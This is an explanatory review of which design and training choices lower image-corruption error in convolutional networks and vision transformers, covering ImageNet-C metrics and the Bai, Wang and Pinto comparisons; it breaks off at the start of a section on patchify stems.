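# Which design elements of convolutional networks and vision transformers lower image corruption error

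## What is corruption error, and which parts of a classifier might change it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which combine many multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, and whose numerical weights an optimizer tunes on labelled examples. They are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a validation set of 50,000 images not used in training. Networks that do well on those photographs do much worse when the photographs are noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. ResNet-50, a convolutional network long used as a reference point, labels 76.1% of the clean validation images correctly but only 39.2% of corrupted ones, according to *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*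 (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020).

Some designs lose less accuracy on corrupted images than others. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers cut it into patches and compare every patch with every other, a step called self-attention. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared one network of each kind at similar size and clean accuracy. The transformer made fewer errors on corrupted images, and they credited self-attention. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, copied other features of the transformer into convolutional networks and reached the same level without self-attention. The dispute is therefore over which parts of a design lower corruption error. Following it requires knowing what the parts are and what the error figures measure, because authors use one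 name for several different quantities.

### How the corrupted images are made

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It consists of the ImageNet validation images altered by 15 corruption algorithms: three for noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four for blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four for weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four for digital corruptions (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each has five severities, so there are 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images.

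The corruption algorithms are short, and YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning package, contains an adapted version of the code with the setting for each severity. Gaussian noise rescales pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, adds a random number to each, and clips the result. The random number has a standard deviation of 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5. Impulse noise replaces between 3% and 27% of the values with the minimum or maximum. Defocus blur averages each pixel with its neighbours inside a disc, whose radius grows from 3 to 10 pixels. The contrast corruption moves each pixel value towards the image's mean, leaving 40% of the original difference at severity 1 and 5% at severity 5. Pixelation shrinks the image to between 60% and 25% of its width and enlarges it again. Fog adds a new random cloud pattern to each image.

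Hendrycks and Dietterich stored the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. TensorFlow's data catalogue lists the images at 224×224 pixels with three colour channels. Researchers may choose their own training data, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles types of corruption it was not trained on. For tuning, they supply four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Some researchers include these in the test and average over all 19 types. Others have moved to newer benchmarks such as ImageNet-3DCC, which *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes.

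### From error rates to a single score

The raw material is the top-1 error: the share of images for which the network's first choice of label is wrong. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a network's error on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption types differ a lot in difficulty, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard approach in computer vision:

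$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

The result, times 100, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better.

A network can earn a low mCE just by being good at classifying images in general. To separate that from resistance to damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a second score that counts only the errors which corruption adds to the clean error $E_{\text{clean}}$:

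$$\text{relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)} .$$

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula omits the brackets, so it is unclear whether to subtract the clean error once or five times. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) includes them, and the bracketed formula fits the figures that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for ResNet-50.

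An example with invented numbers shows how the scores can disagree. Suppose there are only two corruption types, noise and brightness, with one severity each. All entries are percentages.

| Network | Clean error | Noise error | Brightness error | Plain average on corrupted images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (in AlexNet's role) | 40 | 90 | 60 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
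| A | 24 | 72 | 30 | 51 | 65 | 63 |
| B | 34 | 74 | 38 | 56 | 72.8 | 50 |
| C | 24 | 62 | 38 | 50 | 66.1 | 73 |

Network A's corruption errors are 72/90 = 0.80 and 30/60 = 0.50, which average to 0.65. Its relative errors are (72 − 24)/(90 − 40) = 0.96 and (30 − 24)/(60 − 40) = 0.30, which average to 0.63. Network B has higher raw errors than A in every column but a better relative mCE, because its clean error is also higher and corruption adds less to it. Network C has a lower plain average than A but a higher mCE, because dividing by the baseline's error makes a percentage point on brightness, where the baseline makes fewer errors, count for more than a point on noise. The same happens in the real benchmark. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of impulse-noise images and 56.5% of brightness images, so a point of brightness error counts about 1.6 times as much in the mCE as a point of impulse-noise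 error. A design change that lowers error on noise but slightly raises it on brightness or JPEG compression will look better in a plain average than in mCE.

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 came from better accuracy in general. One exception they found is DenseNet-121, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. It has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4). This is only an early hint that design matters separately from accuracy, because Hendrycks and Dietterich give no matched training recipe for the two networks. Later work accounts for clean accuracy by measuring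 effective robustness, the accuracy on altered images beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

### Why ResNet-50 scores both 76.7 and 57.9

Bai and colleagues list ResNet-50 at 57.9 on ImageNet-C and label the figure mCE. That figure is on a different scale from the other ResNet-50's 76.7, so although it is lower, their model is almost certainly not much more robust.

Bai and colleagues' figure of 57.9 for ResNet-50 looks like a plain average of error rates, not a true mCE, which is scaled by AlexNet's error rates. Multiplying ResNet-50's published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates recovers the raw errors, which average about 61%. Rusak and colleagues measured 60.8% directly (39.2% accuracy). The 57.9 is close to both, and Bai and colleagues' network is slightly more accurate on clean images, 76.9% against 76.1%. A true mCE of 57.9 would be very strange, because they trained the network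 for 100 epochs with no regularization except weight decay. It would be five points better than the mCE of 63 achieved by the best single method for making a ResNet-50 more robust to corruption, according to the leaderboard in the benchmark's code repository, as reproduced by ecosyste.ms.

The README that accompanies Bai and colleagues' models, also on ecosyste.ms, supports the same reading. It describes the ImageNet-C figure as an "error rate" over the noise, blur, weather and digital categories and doesn't mention AlexNet. Neither the paper nor the README gives a formula, so the plain average remains an inference, but it's hard to see what else would produce these numbers. Wang and colleagues appear to use the same scale, since their figure for the transformer DeiT-S after 300 epochs of training, 42.8, matches Bai and colleagues' figure.

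This use of the name is defensible. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, even one that is wrong on every image, and dividing by that baseline's 100% error leaves a plain average. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) explicitly uses this baseline and averages over 19 corruption types. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids the confusion by giving both formulas and both scores.

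Dividing a network's plain average by AlexNet's, which is 78.9%, should give a rough estimate of its mCE. For the standard ResNet-50 the estimate is 77.1, compared with 76.7 on the leaderboard. For the ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues trained against learned noise patterns, it is 62.9, compared with 63. The estimates for two other ResNet-50s with special training are also within half a point of the leaderboard. Bai and colleagues' plain average of 57.9 would correspond to an mCE of roughly 73. However, these checks cover only one architecture, and the estimate could be less accurate for a design that changes the balance between errors on noise and errors on brightness.

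*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plots a third measure, mean accuracy over all 19 corruption types at severity 5 only, which leaves out mild and moderate damage. A separate table gives true mCE, with ResNet-50 at the usual 76.7.

Two correct mCE figures may still not be comparable. The leaderboard page notes that Lopes and colleagues, who trained networks on images with noisy patches, started from a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6, almost four points above the usual figure. Some groups apply the corruptions in memory instead of using the stored JPEG files, and Rusak and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks did worse on the stored files. Resizing and cropping also affect results. When Pinto and colleagues changed only the preprocessing of test images, the clean accuracy of one large convolutional network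 rose from 78.16% to 84.49%. An effect of one or two points is therefore meaningful only within a single paper, where one group ran every network through the same pipeline.

From here on, mCE means only the score with AlexNet's errors in the denominator. Mean corrupted error means the plain average, whatever it was called in the original paper. Every figure is labeled with the measure used.

### An image's path through three networks

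The three networks that matter most for the dispute have the same overall structure. A stem of a few layers turns the 224×224 image into a coarser grid, in which each cell holds a list of numbers, its channels. A stack of blocks then revises those numbers, and each block adds its result to its input through a skip connection. The last layer converts the resulting features into 1,000 class scores.

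ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with about 25 million weights. A convolution multiplies the values inside a small window, the kernel, by learned weights and sums them, using the same weights at every position. The network's stem applies a 7×7 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap, and then a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window and also moves by two. This leaves a 56×56 grid, which four stages of blocks shrink to 7×7. Within each block, a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution combines neighbouring positions, and a second 1×1 convolution restores the channels. Each convolution is followed by batch normalization, which rescales every channel using a mean and a variance estimated over many images during training and then frozen. Each block also applies ReLU, an activation function that sets negative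 values to zero, three times.

DeiT-S, with about 22 million weights, is a small vision transformer plus a training recipe that works without extra data. Its stem cuts the image into non-overlapping squares of 16×16 pixels, 196 in all, and sends each through one linear projection. This is a patchify stem. The network then adds a code for each patch's position, since nothing else in a transformer marks where a patch came from. The grid stays at 14×14 through all 12 blocks. Each block has two halves, and the first is self-attention. Every patch produces a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of $d$ numbers. In the notation of Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, with the lists for all patches stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

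$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ measures how well each query matches each key, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. Each patch then receives the weighted average of all the values. Attention thus computes new weights for every image and covers the whole grid, whereas a convolution applies fixed weights to a small neighborhood. The second half of the block is a small two-layer network that processes each patch separately. Its single activation, between the two layers, is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Layer normalization precedes each half of the block. It computes the mean and variance from each patch's own features and, unlike batch normalization, stores no averages.

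ConvNeXt (Liu et al., 2022) is a convolutional network redesigned to resemble a transformer. Its patchify stem divides the image into 4×4 squares, and it keeps ResNet's four stages and shrinking grid. Its token mixer, the part of a block that carries information between positions, is still a convolution, but with a 7×7 kernel. Each block has only one layer normalization and one GELU.

| Part | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ConvNeXt |
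|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | overlapping 7×7 convolution, then pooling | 16×16 patches | 4×4 patches |
| Grid in the blocks | 56×56 down to 7×7 | 14×14 throughout | 56×56 down to 7×7 |
| Token mixer | 3×3 convolution | self-attention | 7×7 depthwise convolution |
| Channels inside the block | narrow middle | wide middle in the second half | wide middle |
| Normalization per block | three batch | two layer | one layer |
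| Activations per block | three ReLU | one GELU | one GELU |

An ordinary convolution mixes positions and channels in one operation. With $C$ channels in and out and a $k\times k$ kernel, it takes $k^2C^2$ multiplications per grid cell. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, which takes $k^2C$ multiplications, and leaves the mixing of channels to 1×1 convolutions, which need little computation. With 96 channels, an ordinary 3×3 kernel takes 82,944 multiplications per cell, while a depthwise 7×7 kernel takes 4,704. This saving makes large kernels practical. Wang and colleagues calculate that enlarging ResNet-50's ordinary kernels from 3×3 to 5×5 would raise the network's total from 4.1 to 7.4 billion operations. In most of their depthwise networks, enlarging the kernels from 3×3 to 13×13 adds about 0.3 billion.

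An inverted bottleneck expands the channels, typically fourfold, and then squeezes them, whereas ResNet-50's block squeezes them before its 3×3 convolution and expands them afterwards. The position of the depthwise convolution affects how much computation the block needs. When Wang and colleagues placed it in the wide middle of an inverted bottleneck, enlarging the kernel from 3×3 to 13×13 added 1.4 billion operations. ConvNeXt places it before the expansion, where there are fewer channels to filter.

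Depthwise convolutions and inverted bottlenecks lower corruption error somewhat. Under one 300-epoch recipe, Wang and colleagues measured a mean corrupted error of 51.2% for ResNet-50, 50.1% with depthwise convolutions, and 47.7% with inverted bottlenecks as well. Part of the gain may come from a stronger network overall, because clean accuracy also rose, from 78.4% to 79.7% and then 80.0%, and the new networks had more channels and used somewhat more computation. DeiT-S had a mean corrupted error of 42.8%, nearly five points lower than the better convolutional version, at almost the same clean accuracy (79.8%).

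Each of the remaining differences might change corruption error in its own way. The stem sets how many pixels enter the first weighted sum, and random noise that differs from pixel to pixel partly cancels when the sum covers many pixels. A larger kernel lets a feature draw on more distant parts of the picture, such as an object's outline, when blur has removed the fine detail nearby. Batch normalization applies means and variances from clean training images to noisy images, whose features are distributed differently. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) addresses this mismatch by re-estimating both statistics from 32 corrupted images.

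## Is the gap between transformers and convolutional networks due to design or training?

Researchers usually train transformers and convolutional networks differently, so comparing the two also means comparing their training methods. They traditionally train ResNets with a simple optimizer and light augmentation, meaning small random changes to the training images. Small vision transformers overfit ImageNet when trained this way, so researchers train them with a different optimizer and heavier augmentation. Early comparisons also used networks of different sizes. Bai and colleagues objected to studies that compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B, a transformer with more than three times as many weights. They tried to match size and training to see how much of the transformer's advantage remained.

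Another of their tests gave them good reason to suspect the training recipe. An attack that pastes four textured patches onto each image left ResNet-50 with 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S with 47.7%. When they trained ResNet-50 with two of the augmentation methods used for DeiT-S, its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%, so the recipe explained the whole difference on that test.

### Changing ResNet-50's recipe step by step

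For the corruption test, Bai and colleagues trained both networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and first used the usual recipe for each kind. They trained ResNet-50 using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which uses one step size for all weights. They cut the step size tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and the only regularization was weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero. They trained DeiT-S with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size to each weight, and lowered the step size smoothly along a cosine curve. They also augmented DeiT-S's training data with RandAug, which applies random edits such as rotations and colour changes; Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

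ResNet-50 and DeiT-S had almost equal clean accuracy, at 76.9% and 76.8%. Mean corruption error was 57.9% for ResNet-50 and 48.0% for DeiT-S, a gap of 9.9 points. Bai and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 with a recipe closer to the transformer's.

| Network and recipe (100 epochs) | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean corrupted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SGD, step schedule | 76.9 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine schedule | 77.4 | 56.9 |
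| ResNet-50, AdamW, cosine schedule | 76.4 | 59.3 |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, RandAug + CutMix | 76.7 | 56.3 |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, Mixup + CutMix | 77.1 | 55.1 |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, all three augmentations | 76.4 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, RandAug + Mixup | 75.7 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50, AdamW, cosine, all three (as for DeiT-S) | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 |

The cosine schedule lowered the error by one point. AdamW raised it by 2.4 points, so the researchers went back to SGD. Augmentation had the largest effect, and the best combination was RandAug with Mixup. Adding CutMix to that pair raised the error. The transformer's complete training recipe gave an error of 55.6%, 3.3 points higher than the best recipe they found for ResNet-50.

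The training recipe alone therefore closes 5.6 of the 9.9 points on ImageNet-C, a bit more than half. Bai and colleagues nevertheless concluded from three tests together that recipe differences are not the key to the gap. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNets get them wrong, the best recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy only from 3.2% to 6.3%, while DeiT-S reached 12.2%. On Stylized-ImageNet, whose images have had their textures replaced, ResNet-50 rose from 8.3% to 10.8%, while DeiT-S reached 13.0%. The paper's conclusion fits the ImageNet-A results but is too strong for ImageNet-C.

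It is also unclear how much of the remaining 4.3-point gap comes from design. Even with the best recipe, ResNet-50 had 1.1 points less clean accuracy than DeiT-S, which probably makes the gap look larger. But Bai and colleagues chose that recipe by its scores on the test sets and did no similar search for DeiT-S, which makes the gap look smaller. They also did not train DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe for this test. They did so only in adversarial training, where a network learns from images with small, deliberately harmful changes, and DeiT-S lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy.

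### How far training can move a single network

The 100-epoch runs were short for a transformer. Bai and colleagues trained both networks again with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe, which adds three more regularizers. ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell by 7.6 points to 50.3%, with no change to its design. DeiT-S also improved, to 42.8%, leaving a gap of 7.5 points.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of similar size with a different recipe. The paper mainly proposes a new training method, but its baselines include ResNet-50 trained with an old and a new recipe from the PyTorch library. The old recipe runs for 90 epochs with little augmentation. The new one runs for 600 epochs with Mixup, CutMix, random edits, random erasing of image regions, softened labels and a running average of the weights. With the new recipe, ResNet-50's mCE fell from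 76.7 to 66.5, and its clean accuracy rose from 75.7% to 80.7%. The drop of 10.2 in mCE corresponds to roughly 8 points of mean corrupted error, which is most of the gap Bai and colleagues started from. The new recipe also tests on slightly larger images (232 pixels instead of 224), so a little of the gain may come from preprocessing.

The same recipe lowered the mCE of MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, only from 86.2 to 86.1, although its score on ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten other corruption types, improved from 86.4 to 82.0. A recipe can thus have very different effects on two convolutional networks, so a result from one may not hold for convolutional networks in general.

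The same group changed one training ingredient at a time in a second paper, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7 with standard training, 71.7 with AugMix, which blends several edited versions of an image, and 73.2 with AutoAugment, which applies edits from a learned list. It was 75.2 with softened labels, 76.4 with dropout (randomly switching off features) and 76.9 with CutMix. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang and colleagues) reports 71.7 with Mixup. As in the table above, Mixup helps against corruption and CutMix does not, though CutMix raises clean accuracy. The DeiT recipe, which contains both, is therefore a reasonable common standard but not the one that makes ResNet-50 most robust.

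In *Robustness Emerges Early*, Yang and colleagues also examined where in the network the gains arise. They attached simple linear classifiers to intermediate layers of ResNet-50 and measured how much accuracy each lost on corrupted images. AugMix, Mixup and a newer full training recipe all reduced the accuracy drop in deep layers, around the 40th and 49th, but hardly changed it at the 1st and 10th. If that holds generally, the usual recipes leave the stem about as vulnerable as before, and a better stem might add to the gains from a good recipe.

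A special training procedure can affect the stem too. The method in *Suppress and Diversify* ranks the stem's filters early in training by how little their outputs change when the input is corrupted. It replaces the less steady half with rearranged copies of the steadier half, then training continues. The layers and their sizes stay the same. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 72.4 under the old recipe and from 66.5 to 61.5 under the new one, while clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points each time. This complicates the argument for design a little, because it means ordinary training does not find the most robust filters a given stem could have. A new stem might help partly by leading training to better filters.

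### What clean accuracy predicts

After 300 epochs, DeiT-S also classified clean images more accurately than ResNet-50 (79.9% against 78.1%). Bai and colleagues therefore considered that comparison unfair and added larger networks, all trained with the 300-epoch recipe.

| Network (300 epochs) | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean corrupted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 45.8 |
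| ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 40.8 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 42.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 38.0 |

DeiT-S has 3.0 points lower error than ResNet-101, which has about twice as many weights and slightly higher clean accuracy. DeiT-B has 2.8 points lower error than ResNet-200.

Effective robustness turns this kind of matching into a number. Taori, Dave and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They take a set of ordinary networks as a baseline and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on altered images from clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is then what it achieves beyond the prediction:

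$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{altered}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

A network that merely classifies better in general moves along the curve and scores zero. If the curve plots error rates instead of accuracies, a robust network lies below it.

The three ResNets in the table can serve as a small baseline. A least-squares line through them predicts a mean corrupted error of

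$$\hat{E}(a)=45.63-2.37\,(a-80.13)$$

for clean accuracy $a$, with both in per cent. For DeiT-S, at 79.9%, the prediction is 46.2%. Its actual error is 42.8%, so its effective robustness is 3.4 points. For DeiT-B the line predicts 41.7% and the actual figure is 38.0%, a difference of 3.7 points. Interpolating between neighbouring ResNets gives 46.4% and 41.6%, which changes little. Of the 7.5 points between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, then, about 4.1 go with better clean accuracy and 3.4 are left over.

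Three points are very few for fitting a line, but the line's shape matters less than differences between laboratories. Taori and colleagues fit their line after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Doing the same here changes the two predictions by about 0.1 point at most. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 under the same nominal 300-epoch recipe and got 78.4% clean accuracy and a mean corrupted error of 51.2%, while the line predicts an error of 49.7% at that accuracy. The same design can therefore differ from the line by 1.5 points, nearly half the advantage the line implies for DeiT-S.

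The slope also applies only to changes in model size, the kind of change that produced it, and changes in training recipe can behave quite differently. When Bai and colleagues added RandAug and Mixup to the 100-epoch ResNet-50, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. On this line, that would mean about 4 points more corruption error, but the error fell by 4.6 points. A ResNet with a better recipe would therefore show positive effective robustness relative to ResNets with a worse one, and someone who did not know the recipes could mistake that for an effect of design.

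Differences in training data also make it hard to isolate the effect of design. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) reports results for ConvNeXt-B with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than ImageNet. Pretraining raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points, from 83.7% to 85.5%, but raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by almost 17 points, from 35.8% to 52.6%. If a pretrained network is compared with a baseline of networks trained on ImageNet alone, we can't tell how much of such a gain is due to design.

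### Can a convolutional network learn robustness from a transformer?

Bai and colleagues' second argument for design came from knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a trained teacher's output probabilities. If DeiT-S's robustness came from something it had learned, a ResNet-50 student might learn it too. They trained ResNet-50 on DeiT-S's outputs with the DeiT recipe for 100 epochs. The student's clean accuracy was 76.7%, close to the teacher's, but its mean corruption error was 54.2%, compared with 48.0% for the teacher. The same ResNet-50 trained without a teacher had an error of 55.6%, so distillation lowered it by 1.4 points.

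When the roles were reversed, a DeiT-S student with ResNet-50 as its teacher had an error of 49.3%, far below the teacher's 55.6% and only 1.3 points higher than DeiT-S on its own. In both cases, the student's error stayed close to what its own architecture usually produces. Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's robustness comes from its architecture and cannot be transferred to a ResNet through training or distillation.

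That is limited evidence for design in a broad sense, because the student only learns to match the teacher on training images. The two can agree on those and still react differently to noise or fog, so a failed transfer is not very surprising. The result doesn't show which part of the design is responsible. Distillation is also not the best training method for ResNet-50, since RandAug and Mixup with SGD had brought it to 52.3% without a teacher.

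Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeiT-S as the teacher and two sets of students. The first set was four ResNet variants with depthwise convolutions. The second was the same four redesigned as Robust-ResNets, which borrow several features from transformers but not self-attention. The teacher's mean corruption error was 42.8%.

| Block type (mean corrupted error, %) | Baseline, no teacher | Baseline, distilled | Redesigned, no teacher | Redesigned, distilled |
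|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | 50.1 | 50.8 | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 47.7 | 47.9 | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution first | 47.9 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution last | 49.0 | 48.5 | 41.6 | 41.0 |

Wang and colleagues stress that the redesigned students beat their teacher on out-of-distribution tests while the baseline students do not. This is true on ImageNet-C, but the redesigned networks also beat DeiT-S when trained without a teacher. Distillation changed the error by −1.1 to +0.7 points and raised it in five of the eight cases. Even the largest improvement, for the redesigned depthwise bottleneck, shrinks from 1.1 to 0.5 points when the student is compared with the average of three undistilled runs (41.7%) instead of the single run in the table.

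The experiment is stronger evidence than the original version that design matters, because the redesign lowers the error by 5.5 to 9.6 points with the teacher held fixed. This doesn't imply that self-attention matters, since the new students have none. The experiment is also no evidence that robustness passed from the transformer to these students.

### Do transformers as a family do better?

Pinto and colleagues doubted that comparing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S could support conclusions about the two families. They criticised Bai and colleagues for matching networks by their number of weights and for using a shortened 100-epoch recipe, which makes DeiT-S perform worse than it could. They also thought ResNet-50 was too old to represent convolutional networks. They instead compared the best published version of each network, trained with its own recipe, usually after training on ImageNet-21K. Their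 main convolutional network was ConvNeXt, and their transformers were ViT, the original vision transformer, and Swin, which starts from 4×4 patches and restricts attention to small windows that shift from block to block.

They tested on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions), ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected validation set) and ImageNet-Sketch, but not on ImageNet-C. The figures are accuracies, so higher is better here.

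| Network | Clean (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | 84.7 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 76.8 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L | 85.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 76.7 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 46.0 |

Pinto and colleagues concluded that there is no clear winner, largely because the rankings on other qualities, such as whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy, changed from test to test. On accuracy alone, ConvNeXt beats the Swin of the same size in seven of the eight comparisons, though it is also slightly better on clean images. Without the larger training collection, ConvNeXt-B stays ahead of Swin-B on all four tests, by between 1.4 and 5.7 points.

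Their results also show that preprocessing can reverse a ranking. With the standard resizing and cropping, ViT-B/16 had 24.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, more than twice the 11.0% of BiT-R50x1, a ResNet variant. With the settings recommended for BiT-R50x1, the ResNet was ahead, with 26.9% to the transformer's 23.3%.

Wang and colleagues report mean corruption error for the small versions, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, which each need about 4.5 billion operations per image. ConvNeXt-T has an error of 41.6% at 82.1% clean accuracy, and Swin-T has 48.4% at 81.4%. The convolutional network's error is 6.8 points lower, a lead almost as large as the one DeiT-S had over ResNet-50 at 300 epochs. Swin-T's error is also 5.6 points higher than that of DeiT-S, another transformer, even though Swin-T is 1.6 points more accurate on clean images. Swin-T seems to have much less of whatever makes DeiT-S resistant to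 corruption, so that resistance evidently doesn't come from being a transformer alone.

A small experiment by Pinto and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one image, so that either half was enough to tell the label, and briefly trained each network on such images. Accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% when they then replaced the photograph with a random one, but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when they replaced the digit instead. All the networks, both convolutional networks and transformers, had learned to use the digit, the easier half, and ignore the photograph. The transformers did not use the whole image even though self-attention can relate every part of an image to every other.

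### What a fair test needs

The networks should share a training recipe, since the recipe alone has moved ResNet-50 by 7.6 points of mean corrupted error in one study and 10.2 points of mCE in another. Conversely, to study the effects of training, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) use only ResNet-50 in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* and exclude even a changed activation function, because small design changes can alter the results considerably. But a shared recipe can still favor one network. AdamW, the standard optimizer for transformers, made ResNet-50 2.4 points worse in Bai and colleagues' short runs. An advantage found under one recipe is more convincing if it also appears under a second, or if each network is also trained with the best recipe that an equal amount of searching can find. That search should use images other than the test set, such as the four extra corruption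 types that come with ImageNet-C.

Compute is a better basis for matching models than the number of weights. Pinto and colleagues give the example of two large ViTs that each have about 305 million weights. The one with 32×32 patches needs about 15 billion operations per image, while the one with 16×16 patches needs about 61 billion because it has more patches to process. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are well matched by compute, at 4.1 and 4.6 billion operations.

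Clean accuracy should also be close. On the ResNet line above, one point of clean accuracy goes with 2.4 points of mean corrupted error, so a half-point difference can produce an apparent effect of more than one point. If a design change itself alters clean accuracy, an exact match is impossible and readers need to consider both figures. An improvement is easiest to credit to robustness when corrupted error falls and clean accuracy does not rise.

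Finally, each network should be trained several times from different random starting weights. Wang and colleagues trained their redesigned networks three times, and the mean corrupted error had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points. At the upper end of that range, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, so a one-point improvement could easily be luck. Results vary more between studies. ResNet-200 has a mean corrupted error of 40.8% in Bai and colleagues' table and 42.2% in Wang and colleagues', so DeiT-B's lead over it is 2.8 points in the first and 4.3 in the second. Yang and colleagues report an mCE of 72.8 for ResNet-50 with AugMix in one paper and 71.7 in another.

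Wang and colleagues' main experiments come closest to meeting these conditions. They use one 300-epoch training recipe and keep most networks near DeiT-S's 4.6 billion operations and usually within two points of its clean accuracy. But they ran the baselines and most of the single-change variants only once, so effects of about a point in these experiments need other evidence to support them.

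## Does cutting the image into patches lower corruption error?

DeiT-S starts by cutting the image into 16×16-pixel patches, while ResNet-50 starts with small overlapping windows. Patches don't require self-attention, so a convolutional network can use them and keep the rest of its design. Wang and colleagues tried this with several patch sizes and used the same set-up for their later experiments on kernels and on activation and normalization layers.

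### Four convolutional networks matched to DeiT-S

Wang and colleagues kept ResNet's four stages and tried four replacements for its block, to see whether a change helped only one kind of block. The depthwise bottleneck keeps ResNet's narrow middle but makes the 3×3 convolution depthwise. The other three blocks are inverted bottlenecks, with the depthwise convolution in the wide middle, before the expansion (as in ConvNeXt), or after the squeeze.

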